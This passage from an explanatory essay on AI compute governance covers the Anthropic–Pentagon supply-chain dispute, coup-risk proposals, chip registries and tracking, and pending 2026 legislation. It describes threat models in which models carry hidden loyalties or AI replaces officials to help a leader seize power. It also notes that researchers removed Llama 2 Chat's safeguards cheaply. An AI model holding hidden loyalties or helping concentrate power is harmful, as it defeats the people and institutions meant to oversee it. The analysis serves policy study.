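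Over a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, and the company feared losing several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 if the measures stood. The measures did not stay fully in force for long, because Lin blocked them on 26 March. Anthropic was able to rent Colossus 1 in May.

On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, out of "a desire to make a public example". She also found that the law Hegseth had cited did not allow him to ban contractors from doing unrelated business with the company. The government made its written case in a four-page memo, warning that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it.

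Anthropic had also challenged a parallel designation, made under a different law from 2018, in the appeals court in Washington. In April, the court refused to suspend that designation while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the prospect of judges managing the military's technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

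On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). This is compatible with Lin's finding, since a model's training can make it refuse a task without anyone at Anthropic intervening. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she did not think the law covered a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

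ABC News also notes that Lin's ruling remained in force. The Pentagon could therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and those its contractors ran for it, but it could not bar contractors from doing other business with Anthropic. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Writing on 20 November in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the court to agree, because it had reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018.

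People disagree about whether the government or Anthropic was the greater danger. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank that backed the government in court, argues that officials who answer to voters should decide how to fight wars, and that a supplier should not be able to veto lawful military operations. Anthropic argues that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. CCIA, an industry association, also objects in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision widens what counts as a supply-chain risk.

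Both sides were worried about a few people having too much power. A company that can refuse to help with mass surveillance can block an abuse, much as officials could in the past by refusing illegal orders. But the company's executives are unelected, and a military that depended on one supplier would have to accept their terms. Competition between labs reduced that dependence but made refusal less effective. Hegseth told Anthropic that many other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. If all the labs had insisted on the same two restrictions, the Pentagon would have found them much harder to replace.

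### What the law can do

The courts limited the government's power over Anthropic, which supports the view that law can contain a concentration of compute. Lin blocked the measures 27 days after Trump and Hegseth announced them, and officials complied. The same courts could order a company to stop building weapons or to open its records.

Court orders still need people to enforce them. If a leader had replaced police and soldiers with AI that put his orders first, a judge's ruling might have no effect. Courts are also slow. Lin took six months to reach her main ruling, and in that time a lab whose AI was improving very fast could get far ahead of everyone else.

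Forethought therefore wants rules in place before AI can help with a coup. It proposes that developers train AI to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone insert hidden loyalties into AI systems. It also proposes that no single person be able to command enough military AI to stage a coup, and that the military buy AI from several independent developers. A leader could try to remove these protections, but Forethought thinks many people would seize power only if an easy opportunity came up. It recommends against a single national AI project unless one is necessary to reduce other risks.

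Some of these rules conflict with what the Pentagon demanded. Under a contract that permits all lawful uses, the developer cannot forbid a legal use that could help someone hold on to power. Such a contract also does not settle who decides whether an order is lawful, which would be the main question in a coup.

### Access to models and title to chips

At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic had more influence over AI than Oracle, although Oracle owned over a million H100e and they owned almost no computing power. This suggests that the people to watch are those who can use the best models without restrictions. A hidden loyalty built into a model is present wherever the model runs, and someone who wanted help planning a coup or hacking a network might need only a few chips.

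A developer's control over its model can also be temporary. Once Anthropic had supplied Claude to the Pentagon, the company couldn't see what users asked and had no technical way to enforce its two restrictions, which were only contract terms. Anyone with a copy of a model and the machines to run it no longer needs the developer's cooperation, at least until a better model comes out.

Large amounts of compute matter most for replacing people. A plotter with the best model and 100 H100e could run about 2,000 copies at Karnofsky's rate, enough for a team of advisers or hackers but far too few to run a government if its officials walked out. Replacing those officials would take tens of thousands of H100e or more, which a lab could rent and a government could rent or commandeer. The most dangerous position is therefore one that lets a person direct both an unrestricted frontier model and a large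 cluster without anyone else's approval. The chief executive of a company that owns its chips and trains its own models is closer to that position than one whose company rents from five providers, and a head of state who can give orders to such companies may be closer still.

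## Whether fewer owners make AI easier to supervise

Concentrated compute could also make AI safer, because a government can inspect a few large data centres but could not inspect the world's billion or more PCs. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres worldwide had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023. Twelve teams of inspectors could spend a week at each of them four times a year.

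Having few owners helps supervision less than having few sites would. Five companies could supply records for 71% of the world's AI capacity, but an inspector needs to know where the chips are and who is using them, and these companies spread their chips over many buildings and rent out much of what they own.

### Why compute is easier to regulate than ideas

Large clusters are hard to hide. Amazon announced one with 20,000 H100s that would need more than 25 megawatts for its servers alone, about as much as 20,000 American households use. Such a site also needs permits, a grid connection and cooling equipment. But some sites could be underground or inside other industrial buildings. Even after finding a data centre, an inspector doesn't know which models it runs.

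Owners can also withhold chips, as when a cloud company cuts off a customer within minutes, which is impossible with an idea once it has been published. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed.

Regulators can count chips and look up their speeds, so they can write rules with numerical thresholds. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set reporting requirements for models trained with more than 10^26 operations and for clusters faster than 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s at their 16-bit peak. Regulators would need the owners' own records to apply such thresholds, because outside counts are much less reliable, as Epoch AI's large correction to its Amazon estimate showed.

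The supply chain also depends on very few companies. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, and TSMC uses them to make most of the world's advanced AI chips. By comparison, Sastry and colleagues note that between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each product covered by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which controls nuclear exports. A register of AI chips could start with the output of a few factories.

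Besides a register, Sastry and colleagues discuss having cloud companies report very large training runs, or ask for a safety audit before a customer deploys a model widely. They want some rules to apply before a model is finished, because afterwards a thief or a careless developer can spread copies that run on very little compute.

### Treating chips like uranium

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, want governments to treat advanced AI chips as they treat enriched uranium. They mainly want to keep the chips from terrorists and small pariah states, which might use AI to make biological weapons or attack power grids. Their system would work like this:

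1. A seller applies for a licence that identifies the chips, the buyer and any planned transfers.
2. Companies with a good record can skip the licence if they report every resale or move.
3. Officers visit data centres to check that the chips are still there, and tamper-evident cameras help them watch between visits.
4. When an owner retires a chip, officials verify that it is out of use, so that nobody can quietly resell it.

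A chip's response time could also help to show where it is. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds is at most 400 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel both ways. A chip in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, would need at least 45 milliseconds. Delaying its answer could only make it seem further away. Hendrycks and colleagues say that chips could switch themselves off after crossing a border, or stop working unless someone regularly renewed their authorisation. They expect these features to reduce smuggling without ending it.

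Large sites are also easy targets. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states could threaten to sabotage a rival's most dangerous AI projects, and that this threat would give the rival a reason to accept inspections. But an attacker could also target the data centres that hospitals and banks rely on for their defence.

Sastry and colleagues discuss the limits of comparing chips with uranium. Chips aren't radioactive, so customs officers can't scan for them in the same way. Someone with a nuclear bomb design still needs the material, while someone who downloads a trained model can skip training, the most expensive step. Hendrycks and colleagues point to a correlation of over 95% between the compute used on a model and its benchmark results. That is a good reason to think rogue actors without many chips can't train a leading model, but they may still be able to run one.

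### From 10,000 chips to one

Better algorithms gradually take capabilities out of the reach of compute rules. Suppose that training a model with some dangerous ability takes 10,000 H100s for three months today, and that algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year. After t years, the same training run needs:

10,000 ÷ 3^t chips

At a threefold drop each year, the number of chips it needs falls from 10,000 to 100 in 4.2 years and to one in 8.4 years.

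| Time from now | Chips needed | Server power | Rent for three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10,000 | 13 megawatts | $44 million |
| 2 years | 1,111 | 1.4 megawatts | $4.9 million |
| 4.2 years | 100 | 130 kilowatts | $440,000 |
| 8.4 years | 1 | 1.3 kilowatts | $4,400 |

All rents are calculated at $2 per chip-hour. A cluster of 100 chips would fit in one room, and a small company could pay for it. If efficiency only doubled each year, it would take 6.6 years to get down to 100 chips and 13.3 years to get down to one. If efficiency improved tenfold each year, it would take two years and four years. Faster chips would shorten all these times, although a single chip might not have enough memory for the job.

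Meanwhile, if the leading labs' largest training runs continued to grow fivefold a year, they would use about 850 times as much compute after 4.2 years. Inspectors at the largest sites would still see the most capable models, but they would no longer see everyone who could train a model with the original dangerous ability. Sastry and colleagues suggest that compute rules may therefore delay access to a capability rather than prevent it. Governments would have to use the delay to prepare defences. Open-source maintainers had a backlog of unfixed flaws in 2026, which suggests that a delay alone achieves little.

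Some dangerous models may already need little compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train. A hundred H100s running at 40% of their 16-bit peak could do that many in a month. Partly for this reason, Biden's order set a threshold 1,000 times lower for models trained on biological sequences than for other models.

Running a model is easier still, and a top gaming card can run open-weight models only months behind the best. Once a developer has published a model, chip rules can limit how many copies someone runs, but they can't stop someone from running a few at home. The model's safeguards don't help much either. Sastry and colleagues describe how researchers removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with $200 and one graphics processor.

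### Rented chips and chips already sold

A rogue group could rent chips instead of buying them. Cloud companies could check the identity of anyone who rents enough to train a very large model. They could identify these customers without reading their data, using information they already have, such as the type of chip, the hours of use and how the machines are connected. The check would affect very few people because training at that scale is expensive. Sastry and colleagues estimate that 10^26 operations would cost at least $100 million, and the speed and prices they assume give about $520 million.

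A customer could still stay below the threshold by splitting a job among several clouds, now that methods such as DiLoCo let distant machines train one model. Concentrated ownership helps here, because a regulator could compare records from five hyperscalers more easily than from hundreds of small firms. But dozens of neoclouds also rent out chips, and every cloud company loses money when it turns customers away. Sastry and colleagues therefore suggest having regulators decide who gets access and cloud companies enforce the decision.

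If world capacity keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, chips sold before a rule takes effect will make up at most 38% of it after one year and 15% after two. But the risk from rogue actors depends more on the number of these chips than on their share. By Epoch AI's estimate, the chips that smugglers brought into China in 2024 and 2025 would be enough for 30 to 160 clusters of 10,000 H100e each. Hendrycks and colleagues think software updates could add location checks to existing chips, but a smuggler has no reason to install an update unless the chip stops working without it.

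### The objection that supervision concentrates power

Anyone with the authority to inspect or switch off the world's largest computers would have great power over whoever depends on them. Sastry and colleagues warn that governments could use such authority to suppress dissent, and that large companies could shape the rules in their own favour. A remote off switch would also be useful to hackers, as would a register of every chip to spies. In its dispute with Anthropic, the US government had no direct way to turn off the lab's computers. If a law had given it that power for emergencies, Anthropic would have found its threats harder to resist.

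Sastry and colleagues thought in 2024 that control over computing was still fairly widely distributed. This was already doubtful for AI chips, since five companies owned most of the world's capacity. Supervision would limit what those companies can do, but it could also protect them from competition if no other company could afford to comply.

The companies' influence may also weaken the rules. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft was much weaker than a rival bill and might make it legally harder to block a dangerous model than it already was. Anthropic said it would revise the draft, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

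One reply is to divide the authority. Sastry and colleagues discuss letting several parties vote on the riskiest training runs. If a run needed approval from three out of five parties, a company would gain little by capturing one. But the voters would need to see sensitive details, and each additional voter could leak them. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI could inspect a site and report only whether it complied. They call this speculative, and it would work only if both sides trusted the AI.

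Another reply is to limit the rules to the largest sites. Data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of the advanced chips produced in 2022, so rules for big clusters could exempt phones, PCs and university machines, as Sastry and colleagues recommend. But the narrower the rules, the sooner a dangerous capability can be developed outside them. In the example above, a rule for clusters of 1,000 chips or more would stop covering the training run after 2.1 years. A lower threshold would cover it for longer, but would also mean supervising many more harmless users. Sastry and colleagues propose reviewing thresholds at least once a year, with appeals to the courts and public reports as safeguards.

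### Rules and bills in December 2026

American states have acted before Congress. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). These laws deal mainly with what developers do and disclose, not with who has the chips.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal proposals. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. As of 4 December, none had become law.

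| Proposal | Who tests the models | Main feature |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Government can limit the inputs to AI development |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to compute governance, because compute is one of the main inputs it could limit. It would also cover models that companies use only internally, which an outside inspector might never see. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes due process for companies, civil penalties, and emergency powers to stop a dangerous model. The emergency powers would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months.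 With efficiency improving threefold a year, a training run that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 1,900 by then.

A separate bill from July would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down (Lieu, 2026, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*). As of September, none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The White House has moved faster than Congress, and its SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December.

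Chip tracking has better prospects, because its supporters want to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for over half a century. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding a group of chip measures to the bill (Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), his approval was the last that three bills needed to join the package. One of them would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

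Another bill, the Chip Security Act, would require exported chips to have a way to show whether anyone had diverted them. The semiconductor industry's association called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). On the day Scott gave his support, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Scott's committee that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

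The act could be much weaker than the system Hendrycks and colleagues propose. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version that a House committee passed in March. That version lets the Commerce Department choose among several methods, so it guarantees neither location signals nor inspections. Any inspections would be "periodic", and Rehman objects that an owner who knows the date can move the chips beforehand. The department would have up to a year to impose the requirement. The requirement would apply only to chips sent to or transferred within foreign countries, but most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States.
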